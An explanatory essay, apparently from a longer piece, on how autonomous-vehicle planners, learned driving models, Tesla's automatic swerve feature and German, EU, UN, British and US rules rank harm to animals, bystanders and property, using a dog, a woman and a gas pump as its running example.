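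The rule about avoiding accidents applies once the dog is in the road. In the formal version, the car assumes the other road user will keep moving as it is now. It then looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision on that assumption and end in a safe position. The manoeuvre must begin within the limits RSS sets with respect to everyone else, and a separate limit applies to sideways acceleration. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must perform it.

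The prediction works better for cars than for dogs, which may turn round. The limit on sideways acceleration also affects whether the car can swerve in time. At 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 mph can move 2 metres sideways within 15 metres of road, but at 2 m/s² it needs 23 metres. A developer who chose the lower limit for comfort would have ruled out swerving for this dog.

Suppose the developer allows the harder swerve. The car can't swerve left, because it would hit somebody in the queue. If the forecourt on the right has a clear strip long enough to stop in, RSS requires the swerve. If the only way through leads into the pump or the woman, RSS forbids it, so the car brakes and may hit the dog. The formal definition covers collisions with other road users, so the developer must make sure the planner also treats the pump as an obstacle.

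Mobileye's explanations differ on whether a car may cross a kerb to avoid a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* requires a car to veer away from an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders. *RSS Explained* requires this only if the car can avoid the crash "safely and legally". Driving over a kerb towards a gas pump would probably be acceptable only under the first version.

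Shashua (2017), Mobileye's chief executive, supports the looser version in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*. He wrote that a car may break traffic law to escape a collision but may not exchange one crash for another that seems milder. He reasoned that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. This worry is reasonable, since the driver in Utah who swerved for a dog hit a parked car with a baby in it.

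However, the same restriction gives a bad answer if a child runs out instead of a dog and the car can avoid the child only by scraping an empty parked car, because RSS would not allow the scrape. Shashua accepts that society may want such trades, and says the model could allow them by holding whoever started the chain responsible for all the resulting crashes, but Mobileye chose not to include this. RSS therefore implicitly ranks causing any second collision as worse than failing to avoid the first, whatever the car would hit in each.

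*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) instead criticises RSS for describing motion in equations without stating its duties in formal logic. Without that logic, nobody can derive what the duties imply when they are combined. The paper adds a logic in which avoiding aggressive driving is obligatory and driving assertively is permitted. This could help developers find conflicts between rules before a car meets them on the road, but it doesn't establish how much a dog or a pump matters.

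Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't require RSS or set values for these assumptions. Two companies can therefore follow the standard but make different assumptions about what might come out of a queue, so one company's car may slow down when the other's doesn't.

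### Adding up the expected harm

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed that a car choose between paths by comparing their expected harm. For a path X, he adds up the possible outcomes x:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

P(x|X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes path X, and s(x) is the severity of that outcome. The break-even weight comes from comparing a dog's death with a human injury, which is this sum with only two outcomes.

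Goodall's example is a bus that veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Only squeezing past could avoid a crash, but it would lead to a more dangerous collision than the head-on one if the bus didn't return to its lane. A planner that compared only the best outcomes, or only the worst, would ignore one of these possibilities. The sum includes both, if someone can express property damage, injury and death on one scale. Goodall doesn't calculate such a scale, and he considers the severity function the most morally difficult part of the formula.

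Even an agreed scale can produce unfair decisions. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. Because a helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely, a planner that minimises the cost of the damage would hit the rider wearing one, which would punish him for taking a precaution.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner designed to avoid this kind of unfairness. At every time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, chiefly by whether they avoid a collision and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. It then chooses the best-scoring path in the best level available. Valid paths are scored on risk, comfort and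 progress towards the destination. If no path is valid, only risk counts.

Risk in this planner is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the spread of its predictions gives the probability. The harm comes from how suddenly the collision changes a road user's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

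Here m_A and m_B are the masses, v_A and v_B are the speeds, and α is the collision angle. The planner puts Δv and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact into a logistic function, which gives a harm score between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this function to American crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

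The velocity formula gives these results for an 1,800 kg car that hits a stationary object at 30 mph. All the masses are assumptions, and the pump is assumed to break away freely from its base.

| Object struck | Mass | Change in the car's speed | Change in the object's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 30 kg | 0.5 mph | 29.5 mph |
| Woman | 70 kg | 1.1 mph | 28.9 mph |
| Gas pump | 200 kg | 3 mph | 27 mph |
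| Stopped car | 1,800 kg | 15 mph | 15 mph |

The dog and the woman experience almost the same sudden change of speed. The planner counts her injuries but not the dog's, because the harm model covers only people. If the perception system mistook the dog for a pedestrian, the planner would treat the dog's risk as a person's.

Even if the software classifies the dog correctly, the dog could affect the choice of path as an obstacle, since the planner ranks paths without a collision higher. But if every path hits something, only the risk to people counts, and hitting the dog at 30 mph scores hardly worse than hitting it at 5 mph. If another car is close behind, the formula would even favor braking less. Nobody would knowingly ask for that result, but it follows from the published formula unless a developer adds a term for harm to animals.

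The planner combines four principles for distributing risk among people:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk, which the planner should keep low. J_E measures how unequal people's risks are. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. Raising it to a power reduces its influence somewhat. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for creating them, but never to zero. Each w is an adjustable weight.

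The greatest-harm principle strongly protects the woman at the pump, because it gives nearly the full penalty to any path with even a small chance of hitting her at speed. The average-risk principle also counts against the swerve, since swerving endangers her while braking mostly endangers the dog. With no penalty for harming animals, the planner would hardly ever drive onto an occupied forecourt to save one.

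The equality principle can lead the planner to choose a path that makes one person worse off and helps nobody. Suppose one road user faces a risk of 1 per cent and another faces 5 per cent. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, so with equal weights these two terms add up to 7. If another path raises the first person's risk to 5 per cent and leaves the second person's unchanged, the average is 5 and the difference is zero. The total falls to 5, so the planner chooses that path. This example leaves out responsibility and assumes that the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. A low enough weight on equality would prevent this result, but Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests and left the final weights to public debate.

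Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which protected only its own car, and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner left its own car about as safe as the selfish one did and reduced the risk to others, above all pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because there were few of them and the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the study did not test the responsibility principle.

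Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. If a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its software may have detected enough room, but the other driver doesn't know the car is coming. The physical danger to each side can also differ, as in a collision between a car and a truck.

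The planner calculates two risks for each encounter. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses the car's estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car. The planner can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two, called collective risk. Tests of these settings covered 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a highway.

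Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, the collective setting lowered the estimated risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Minimising only the risk to others gave the highest total risk, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently reducing others' risk much further. In one T-junction scenario, the car turned in front of the traffic when it minimised only its own risk, but waited under the collective setting. The results depend partly on levels of uncertainty that Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles didn't react.

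At the gas station, the woman probably has her back to the road and doesn't expect a car to come over the kerb. A planner that estimated her uncertainty would assign a higher risk to swerving than one that used only its own sensors. It would also assign a higher risk to braking, because a driver behind may not have seen the dog and may not expect the car to brake. The planner therefore has to estimate what both people can see before it can determine which move is worse under collective risk.

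### What makes a gas pump different

To account for the gas station properly in its choice, the software has to recognise the pump as a pump, estimate what would happen to it if the car hit it, and consider what could happen after that. The published planners fall short mainly in the last two steps.

A concrete post and a plastic one may look similar to sensors but do very different damage. Some deployed software, such as Waymo's planner, has accounted for this with a "damage score" for objects. A gas pump is harder to score because the car may knock it over easily, and the breakage that protects the passengers also releases the fuel. As the table shows, hitting a pump that breaks away changes the car's speed by only 3 mph, so an estimate based on the jolt to the passengers would rate the crash as mild.

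None of the published designs described above calculates the chance of a fire. RSS doesn't rank crashes by severity. Geisslinger's planner estimates harm from masses, speeds, and the angle and area of impact. Tolksdorf's uses speeds, headings and the parts of the vehicles that touch. Its examples predict only two seconds ahead, which is too short to follow a fuel leak. Goodall's sum could include a fire, but someone would have to add it as an outcome and give it a severity and a probability.

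Leaving it out can reverse the decision. The next table uses invented numbers, counting one serious injury as 1 and the dog's death as 0.04. It assumes that only one of the listed outcomes can happen.

| Outcome | Severity | Probability if the car brakes | Probability if it swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog dies | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Car seriously injures the woman | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Fire seriously injures three people | 3 | 0 | 0.002 |

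The expected harm of braking is 0.008. Without the fire in the last row, the expected harm of swerving is 0.005, so the car swerves. Including the fire raises it to 0.011, so the car brakes. The fire is less likely than the impact with the woman, but it contributes more than half of the expected harm of swerving.

Nobody has a good estimate of that last probability, and news reports can't provide one. Including the fire in the principle about the greatest harm would also cause problems, because that principle applies regardless of probability. A car might then avoid driving past any gas station unless the developer programmed it to disregard sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

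A simpler solution is to mark forecourts on the map and add a large penalty for entering them during an emergency. The software would then not have to predict fuel leaks in a fraction of a second. The penalty would have to depend on speed, since a robotaxi may properly enter a forecourt at walking pace to pick someone up. It would also have to be outweighed when the alternative was worse, for example if braking in the lane would hit a child and the forecourt was empty. The developer would still be ranking harms, but by setting a penalty for a place instead of calculating one for each possible crash.

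### Learning from drivers, rewards and raters

A neural network can learn to drive without anyone specifying how bad it is to hit a dog. In imitation learning, engineers train the network on recordings of human driving until its paths resemble the drivers' paths. The training error is typically the squared distance between the two. The network therefore also learns from drivers who swerved for a dog without checking whether anyone was beside them.

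This method has particular difficulty with rare emergencies because recordings of ordinary driving contain few dogs at close range and hardly any beside a gas pump. Training can also average good examples into a bad path. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts one average path will steer the car straight into it. Developers can avoid this by having the network predict several separate paths, but the software still has to choose between them.

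In reinforcement learning, the software tries different actions, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Suppose the penalties are 100 for any collision and 10 for leaving the road. On the street by the gas station, a car that has learned to minimise its total penalty will leave the road whenever this reduces the probability of a collision by more than 10 percentage points. Using the same penalty for all collisions also means that hitting a plastic bin counts as much as hitting a child.

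In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and other researchers, mostly at Waymo, combined imitation of human drivers with simple rewards that discouraged collisions and driving off the road. The rewards reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38 per cent. Such rewards can make driving safer without a detailed ranking of what the car might hit.

Tesla trains its FSD network partly in this way. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), a tracking site's copy of Tesla's release notes, lists "improved handling of small animals" among the changes. Tesla achieved this by concentrating reinforcement learning on harder examples and adding rewards for "better proactive safety". The notes don't specify the size of the rewards, what the cars may risk to save an animal, or whether they now brake earlier, steer more, or do both.

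Developers can also train software on rankings from human raters, who compare possible paths and score the ones they prefer. Raters have done this for Waymo's benchmark of rare driving situations. If they see only a short clip of the dog and the road, they can't consider a woman outside the frame. Their scores also reflect other things they like about a path, such as smoothness, and the software can't separate these from safety.

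Recent systems also use language models, which are trained on text that describes dogs and gas stations in far more contexts than a car will ever encounter. In late 2025, NVIDIA published Alpamayo-R1, a model that generates a short explanation of cause and effect along with each path. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and agreement between the explanation and the path. Waymo has described a model based on Google's Gemini that helps its cars with unusual scenes. For example, the model can suggest going another way when a vehicle is on fire, even if there is enough room to pass. A car needs the same sort of general knowledge near a gas pump, but predicting a fire that the car itself might start is harder than avoiding one that its cameras can already see.

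A written explanation may not reveal how the software ranks harms. The model could write "braking because the forecourt is occupied" yet produce the same path if the forecourt were empty. Training it to make the text and the path agree doesn't show that one caused the other. The slower language model may also respond too late to help when the dog is only a second away.

A developer could learn more by changing the scene and rerunning the software. It could replace the dog with a child or a plastic bag, or take the woman away from the pump, and record when the car switches from braking to swerving. Repeating this at many speeds and distances would give an estimate of the break-even weight, and running the same tests after an update would show whether the weight had changed. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the software.

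### Tesla's conditions for an automatic swerve

Since September 2026, Tesla has sold cars with Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that can swerve without the driver asking. It turns on FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, while a person is driving manually. According to Teslarati (2026), a news site about Tesla, the feature does this when a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it, or when the driver seems inattentive or may have switched FSD off by accident.

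For the frontal collision, Teslarati reports that the car must be on a highway at less than 85 mph, it must detect no pedestrians or cyclists, and the road must not be slippery. Notebookcheck specifies divided highways and adds that the steering must be working. According to *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, the danger must also be a collision with another vehicle ahead. If so, a dog would not trigger the feature.

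Teslarati attributes the limits to Tesla's release notes, but the available copies of the notes don't include them. Tessie's copy has only the trigger for inattention and accidental disengagement. *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie* (eastexsteve, 2026), a forum user's copy of the notes for a slightly earlier version, has both triggers but no limits. Both copies refer drivers to the owner's manual, which may be the source of the limits. The press accounts largely agree, but they could all have the same source, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than Tesla's own text would be.

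Under these limits, the feature would not swerve for the dog by the gas station, because the street isn't a highway and a woman is standing beside the path the car would take. Limiting swerves to fast roads with good grip fits the physics of braking and steering.

Tesla's condition about pedestrians and cyclists amounts to a harm ranking, because it rules out moving danger from the people in the car to someone on foot. If the car is about to hit a stopped truck and could steer onto the shoulder, but its cameras detect a person there, it won't steer, even though its passengers may be badly hurt. Tesla has not published a similar rule about driving into property, so readers can't tell from the limits alone what the car would do if the shoulder had a gas pump on it and nobody nearby.

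The trigger for inattention is much broader. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that it works at about 36 to 137 km/h (22 to 85 mph) and isn't restricted to controlled-access highways. If a driver travelling at 30 mph reached into the back seat just as the dog ran out, FSD could take over on the street by the gas station. Whether the car braked or steered would then depend on the learned network. Teslarati describes one of the first videos from owners, in which FSD came on as the car was about to hit a kerb. The published limits on frontal collisions don't show what the network would do in such a case.

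The driver would also have less chance than usual to override the car. According to Teslarati, the accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre and light braking doesn't cancel it, so the driver has to turn the wheel firmly. MotorBox's *Tesla Automatic Collision Evasion* (2026), an Italian report citing Electrek, notes that Tesla hasn't explained how the system decides that a sudden swerve is safer than braking, so drivers can tell from the known limits when the car may attempt a swerve, but not what the software would allow it to hit.

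### Do engineers need to think about dilemmas?

Many engineers dislike questions like whether the car should hit the dog or the pump. They point out that nobody writes code to choose a victim. A well-designed car slows down when it can't see and leaves enough room to stop, so it should rarely face such a choice. When it does, its estimates are uncertain, and braking in the lane is usually a good response. Shashua calls this approach "math not morals".

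Slowing to 25 mph beside the queue protects the dog, the woman and the passengers better than an elaborate theory about who matters most. A planner that relied too heavily on its estimates of harm could also be dangerous, because it might swerve in response to a false one. At city speeds, a simple preference for braking will often work better than a complex calculation based on bad numbers.

But good driving can't prevent every dilemma. Goodall notes that even a perfect car will share the road with people, animals and debris whose movements it can't fully predict. He also quotes questions from a profile of Google's self-driving team: "What if a cat runs into the road? A deer? A child?" A rule that the car should avoid the child no matter what, but the cat only when it is safe, would already rank the two, and the software would still need a threshold for what counts as safe enough.

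Programming a car to follow the law doesn't remove the need to weigh harms either. Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane and a double yellow line makes it illegal to go around. A sensible driver would cross the line if nothing was coming, but software that followed the law literally would wait until someone cleared the branch. To let the car pass, an engineer has to decide how much risk of meeting an oncoming car is acceptable to continue the trip.

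Goodall thinks a different objection may be the strongest. If driverless cars will save lives, any research that delays them could lead to deaths, even if it makes the cars' decisions more ethical. He replies that a lower total of deaths might still be unacceptable if, for example, more cyclists died, and that the cars need the public's trust. The objection gives engineers a reason not to postpone a safer car until philosophers agree on how it should treat dogs. But engineers could check what their existing cost functions imply while the cars are on the road, so the objection gives them much less reason to avoid doing that.

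These trade-offs also arise when no crash is near. Goodall gives the example of moving over the centre line to leave more room for a cyclist, which makes the cyclist safer but increases the risk from oncoming traffic. Driving software makes similar trade-offs whenever it uses a cost function to choose how close to pass a parked car or how long to wait at a junction, and the function's weights on time, comfort and collisions determine who carries the risk.

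Slowing down beside the queue involves the same kind of trade-off. Driving past 200 metres of stationary traffic takes about 15 seconds at 30 mph and 18 seconds at 25. If each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides included one such queue, the lower speed would add about 420 hours a week to its passengers' travel time. Nothing would emerge from most of those queues, so a developer has to decide whether the added time is justified by the dogs and children that slower cars would avoid hitting.

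## What laws and official guidelines put first

Some laws limit how developers of driverless cars can weigh one harm against another. German law sets an order of priority among harms, and the European Union has similar rules. Britain and the United States mostly require a car to be safe enough overall and let the developer decide how to rank harms.

### People before animals and property

In 2016, Germany's transport minister asked 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Their report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains 20 rules. Under Rule 7, when a dangerous situation is unavoidable despite every technical precaution, the software "must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property" if this can prevent personal injury.

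The Next Web's *Germany's self-driving car solution* (2017) shortened rule 7 in its headline to "Kill animals, damage property, protect humans", and gave the example of a dog that freezes in front of a car on a highway. The headline leaves out the rule's condition, which doesn't permit a car to hit a dog it could safely stop for. Rule 5 also calls for defensive driving to prevent such conflicts. On the street by the gas station, that means slowing down beside the queue before any dog appears.

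Rule 7 groups animals with property, but the commission argued that animals deserve protection because they are sentient. It wrote that if personal injury can be ruled out, protecting "highly developed animals" should have priority over avoiding "simple (calculable) damage to property". A car should therefore dent a fence rather than kill a dog, provided that nobody gets hurt. The commission didn't define "highly developed", so it's unclear whether the term covers ducks, though it surely covers dogs.

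Under Rule 9, the software may not distinguish between possible human victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset them against each other, for example by steering at one person to save several. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the same rule.

The commission reconciled the two by comparing such programming to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Software that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest of all of them, including those it injures. Sacrificing a particular person once the emergency has begun is different, because that person gains nothing. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can't save them all.

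In 2021, the German parliament set priorities for driverless vehicles in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move these vehicles from trials into regular operation. Section 1e requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it may not weigh people's lives differently based on personal characteristics.

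Section 1e doesn't mention animals, so a developer has to look elsewhere to decide how much importance to give a dog. The German constitution makes animal protection an aim of the state. The civil code distinguishes animals from things, but applies the rules on things to them where no special rule exists. Both support ranking a dog above a fence, but neither assigns a numerical weight to either. Section 1e also omits the last sentence of the commission's rule 9, which forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them.

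### European and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, including robotaxis. As adopted in 2022, it requires the software to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". It also bans weighting people by personal characteristics, in wording much like that of section 1e. The software may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, which protects the woman at the pump even if someone standing on a forecourt doesn't count as a road user.

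The regulation also requires developers to consider how vulnerable road users are. A pedestrian is more vulnerable than someone in a car, so the software may presumably be more careful around pedestrians. But a frail old man is also more vulnerable than a young one, and age is a personal characteristic. One way to satisfy both requirements is to estimate injuries separately for pedestrians and vehicle occupants without using age, as Geisslinger's planner does.

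The regulation's examples of things a car must detect include wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo, but not animals. The list is open-ended, though, and a dog that runs into the road could easily count as a "suddenly appearing obstacle". The car must brake or steer in response to such an obstacle to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. These provisions therefore favour avoiding the dog, but they don't require the car to take into account how badly the dog would be hurt.

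Worldwide rules for driverless systems are on the way. The vehicle-regulation forum of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions because some countries approve a vehicle before its maker can sell it, while others, including the United States, let the maker certify it. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, identifies the two versions as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

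Regulation 185 was still a draft in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. The global technical regulation becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

UN News (2026) reports that a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, supported the draft rule but complained that this standard lacks a defined baseline and an agreed way to measure it. The complaint is fair in the case of the dog. A competent driver might take between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds to react. At 30 mph, with the dog 15 metres ahead, the quicker driver would hit it at about 21 mph and the slower one at full speed.

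The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this unachievable because sensors can't see everything, other road users are unpredictable, and cars need room to stop. But the word "cause" makes the requirement less absolute than the Alliance's objection implies. If a dog runs in front of a car travelling at a sensible speed, the dog arguably causes the collision, whereas a car that steers around the dog and hits a pump has caused a collision itself. The wording therefore favours braking over swerving, much as Mobileye's RSS does by treating causing a second crash as worse than failing to avoid the first.

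Negotiators have discussed both points in their guidance on the rules. *ADS guidance and interpretation*, on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal to stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, since a car can't always avoid someone who appears suddenly. Another proposal, in the site's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add "animals and children" to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are beside the road or under the car. It groups them because neither can be expected to follow traffic rules or respond predictably to a vehicle's signals. The site doesn't record whether the negotiators accepted this proposal. If they did, manufacturers would have to plan for dogs explicitly, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept to save one.

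### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act doesn't rank people, animals and property, or prescribe what a car should do in an unavoidable collision. The government could include such rules in the statement, or keep it as general as the Act.

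A fleet could meet an overall standard like this and still handle dogs badly. Suppose it injures half as many people as careful drivers would but hits twice as many dogs. Whether it passes depends on whether "safety" includes the safety of dogs, which the Act doesn't specify.

American federal law does not rank the harms that driverless cars should avoid. The statute behind the federal safety standards concerns unreasonable risks of accidents, deaths and injuries, and NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates such a risk. Voluntary federal guidance issued in 2016 listed ethical considerations among the matters that developers should address, including conflicts between the safety of people in different cars. The 2017 version left ethical considerations off the list.

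The UN rules don't change this by themselves. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that have signed the relevant agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and must give reasons if they decide they can't. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that American safety standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to test their own cars against them, which would be difficult with a phrase such as "competent and careful".

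Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a manufacturer must certify that its driverless cars are designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. This exception could let a car swerve across a solid line to avoid a child. It probably wouldn't let a car mount the kerb to save a dog, because a dog isn't a road user in the ordinary sense.

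### What the law expects of human drivers

A standard based on careful human drivers depends on what a careful driver does when an animal runs out. German courts have dealt with this mostly in disputes over who pays for the damaged car. In 1996, the Federal Court of Justice refused to make an insurer pay after a driver swerved for a hare, because the danger of swerving was out of proportion to the danger from such a small animal. In 2007, the same court held that a person who swerved a rental car for a fox had not necessarily been grossly negligent, even if swerving was the wrong decision, because a driver may swerve by reflex.

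In both rulings, the courts considered the danger the animal posed to the car and its occupants, and gave little weight to the animal's life. A large dog is heavier than a fox, but at 30 mph it still poses little danger to the people in a car. Swerving towards a gas pump to avoid one would be hard to justify under the reasoning in the hare case.

German traffic rules forbid a driver with someone behind to brake hard without a compelling reason, and courts have disagreed about whether a small animal counts as a compelling reason. In the English case *Parkinson v Liverpool Corporation* (1950), a bus passenger was hurt when the driver braked suddenly for a dog, and the Court of Appeal found that the driver had not been negligent.

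Many American states have a sudden-emergency doctrine. If a driver faces an emergency that he didn't create, the jury judges him by what a reasonable person would have done in the same emergency, not by what looks best in hindsight. A driver who swerves for a dog and hits a pump might escape liability if he wasn't speeding or looking at his phone. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on the doctrine, because ordinary negligence law already takes the circumstances into account.

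The doctrine excuses a driver because he has no time to think. A robotaxi also has only a second to react, but its developer had years to decide how it should respond to a dog, so the excuse is much weaker for software. The German commission raised a similar difficulty in rule 8. A court can forgive one driver's decision after reviewing the circumstances, but a programmer can't easily turn that judgment into a general rule for future cases.

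In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after an accident that injures horses, cattle, asses, mules, sheep, pigs, goats or dogs, but not cats. New York's equivalent law includes cats. The British rule exists so that the animal's owner can be found, and does not govern how hard a driver should try to avoid each species. If a developer used the list as a harm ranking, the car would take more care to avoid a goat than a cat, which the Act does not require.

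### The dog, the woman and the pump

The German and European rules favour braking when a woman is standing at the pump, because swerving could injure her, while braking mainly endangers the dog. Steering left could also injure people in the queuing cars. British and American law leads to the same result less directly, since a careful driver wouldn't steer towards a bystander to save an animal.

Even danger to the passengers might not justify steering towards the woman at the gas station. Suppose the animal in the road is a cow instead of a dog, and hitting it could seriously injure the people in the car. Under the commission's rule 9, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. The woman drove to the gas station, but she probably counts as uninvolved while she fills her tank. The EU regulation is a little weaker. It forbids the car's software to give her life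 less weight than the passengers' lives, but leaves open whether it may give them equal weight.

If nobody is on the forecourt, the priorities are less clear. If the car would hit only an ordinary fence, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving would put the dog first, as long as the swerve can't hurt the passengers. In most American states, the law treats both the dog and the fence as property, so it gives developers no such ranking. A gas pump is also property, but the damage from hitting it is hardly "calculable", because the collision may do a few thousand dollars of damage or start a fire that injures the passengers, the clerk in the shop and the firefighters.

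The commission considered cases in which damage to property could go on to injure people, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It concluded that a car can't consistently minimise personal injury unless its software also estimates the injuries that follow from damaged property. It still adopted the simple rule, because engineers could build it now and it would prevent most injuries, whereas they couldn't yet build a perfect one.

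Under this rule, the software should count the risk of a fire at the pump as a danger to people, and only the cost of repairs as damage to property. On that reading, avoiding the pump may take priority over avoiding the dog even on an empty forecourt, because a fire could still reach people. The rule doesn't specify how likely a fire must be to outweigh the dog's life.

### When every option carries some risk

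If a car applied a strict order of priority literally, it would almost never take the dog into account. It would first compare the expected injury to people on each path, and would consider the dog only if two paths were exactly equal. Planners calculate risks to many decimal places, so exact ties almost never occur.

Suppose a dog is standing in the road and the car has plenty of room to stop. Suppose also that braking has a 10-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, perhaps a passenger without a seat belt or a driver behind, while driving into the dog has a 1-in-a-million chance. A car that followed a strict order, with human safety first, would drive into the dog, however small the difference in risk. With these invented figures, if braking always saves the dog and driving on always kills it, such cars would kill about 111,000 dogs for every human injury they prevented.

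Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules were never meant for this case. Rule 7 addresses hazardous situations that "prove to be unavoidable", and section 1e also applies its ranking to unavoidable harm. A car with room to stop doesn't have to choose between harms, so it should brake. The commission also accepted that driving always involves some risk, and asked only that automated cars do less harm overall than human drivers.

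This is the most sensible way to read the German rules. It fits the EU regulation less well, because that regulation lists the priority for human life under its requirements for normal traffic, not those for emergencies. Even in normal traffic, the priority can't be absolute, because a car that had to eliminate every risk to people couldn't drive at all. The regulation instead defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles.

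The reply still leaves developers with the practical problem of programming a car to determine when a conflict has become unavoidable. In the original scenario, the car needs 15.3 metres to stop and has 15, so slightly better tyres or a damp patch could determine whether the dog survives. The woman's injury is also uncertain, whichever way the car goes. The rules refer to harms that will happen or that the car can prevent, but the planning software can only estimate probabilities.

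One solution is for the software to ignore small differences in risk to people. Suppose it treats two paths as equally safe if their risks to people differ by less than 10 in 100,000, and then picks the one that is better for the dog. The following example uses invented risks.

| Path | Risk of injuring a person | Effect on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 10 in 100,000 | Dies |
| Brake hard | 18 in 100,000 | Injured |
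| Brake hard and steer slightly | 26 in 100,000 | Unhurt |

Hard braking ranks above gentle braking because it raises the risk to people by only 8 and the dog survives. Slight steering ranks above hard braking for the same reason. But gentle braking ranks above slight steering, because steering raises the risk by 16 and people come first. Every option ranks below another, so the software has no best choice.

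It can avoid the circle by comparing every path with the safest one available. Here it would reject steering slightly, which is 16 above the safest path, and then choose hard braking, which is better for the dog than the other remaining path. Geisslinger's planner has a related safeguard, but it uses a fixed maximum acceptable risk instead of a comparison with the safest path.

Either way, someone has to choose the limit. A developer who allows up to 10 in 100,000 of extra risk to people to save a dog from certain death accepts up to one human injury for every 10,000 dogs saved. The limit therefore works like a weight in the expected-harm calculation, even if the company says its policy puts people first. The exact limit hardly matters for the swerve towards the occupied pump, because the assumed 1-in-100 chance of seriously injuring someone is 100 times higher than this example allows. It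 matters much more for hard braking with another car close behind, where the extra risk to people may be low enough to justify braking for the dog.

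## What people say the car should do

German and European law puts people before dogs but leaves open how much extra risk to people a car may accept to save a dog. One way to set that limit is to ask the public. Most researchers who have done so used versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill one group unless someone diverts it towards another.

### The Moral Machine

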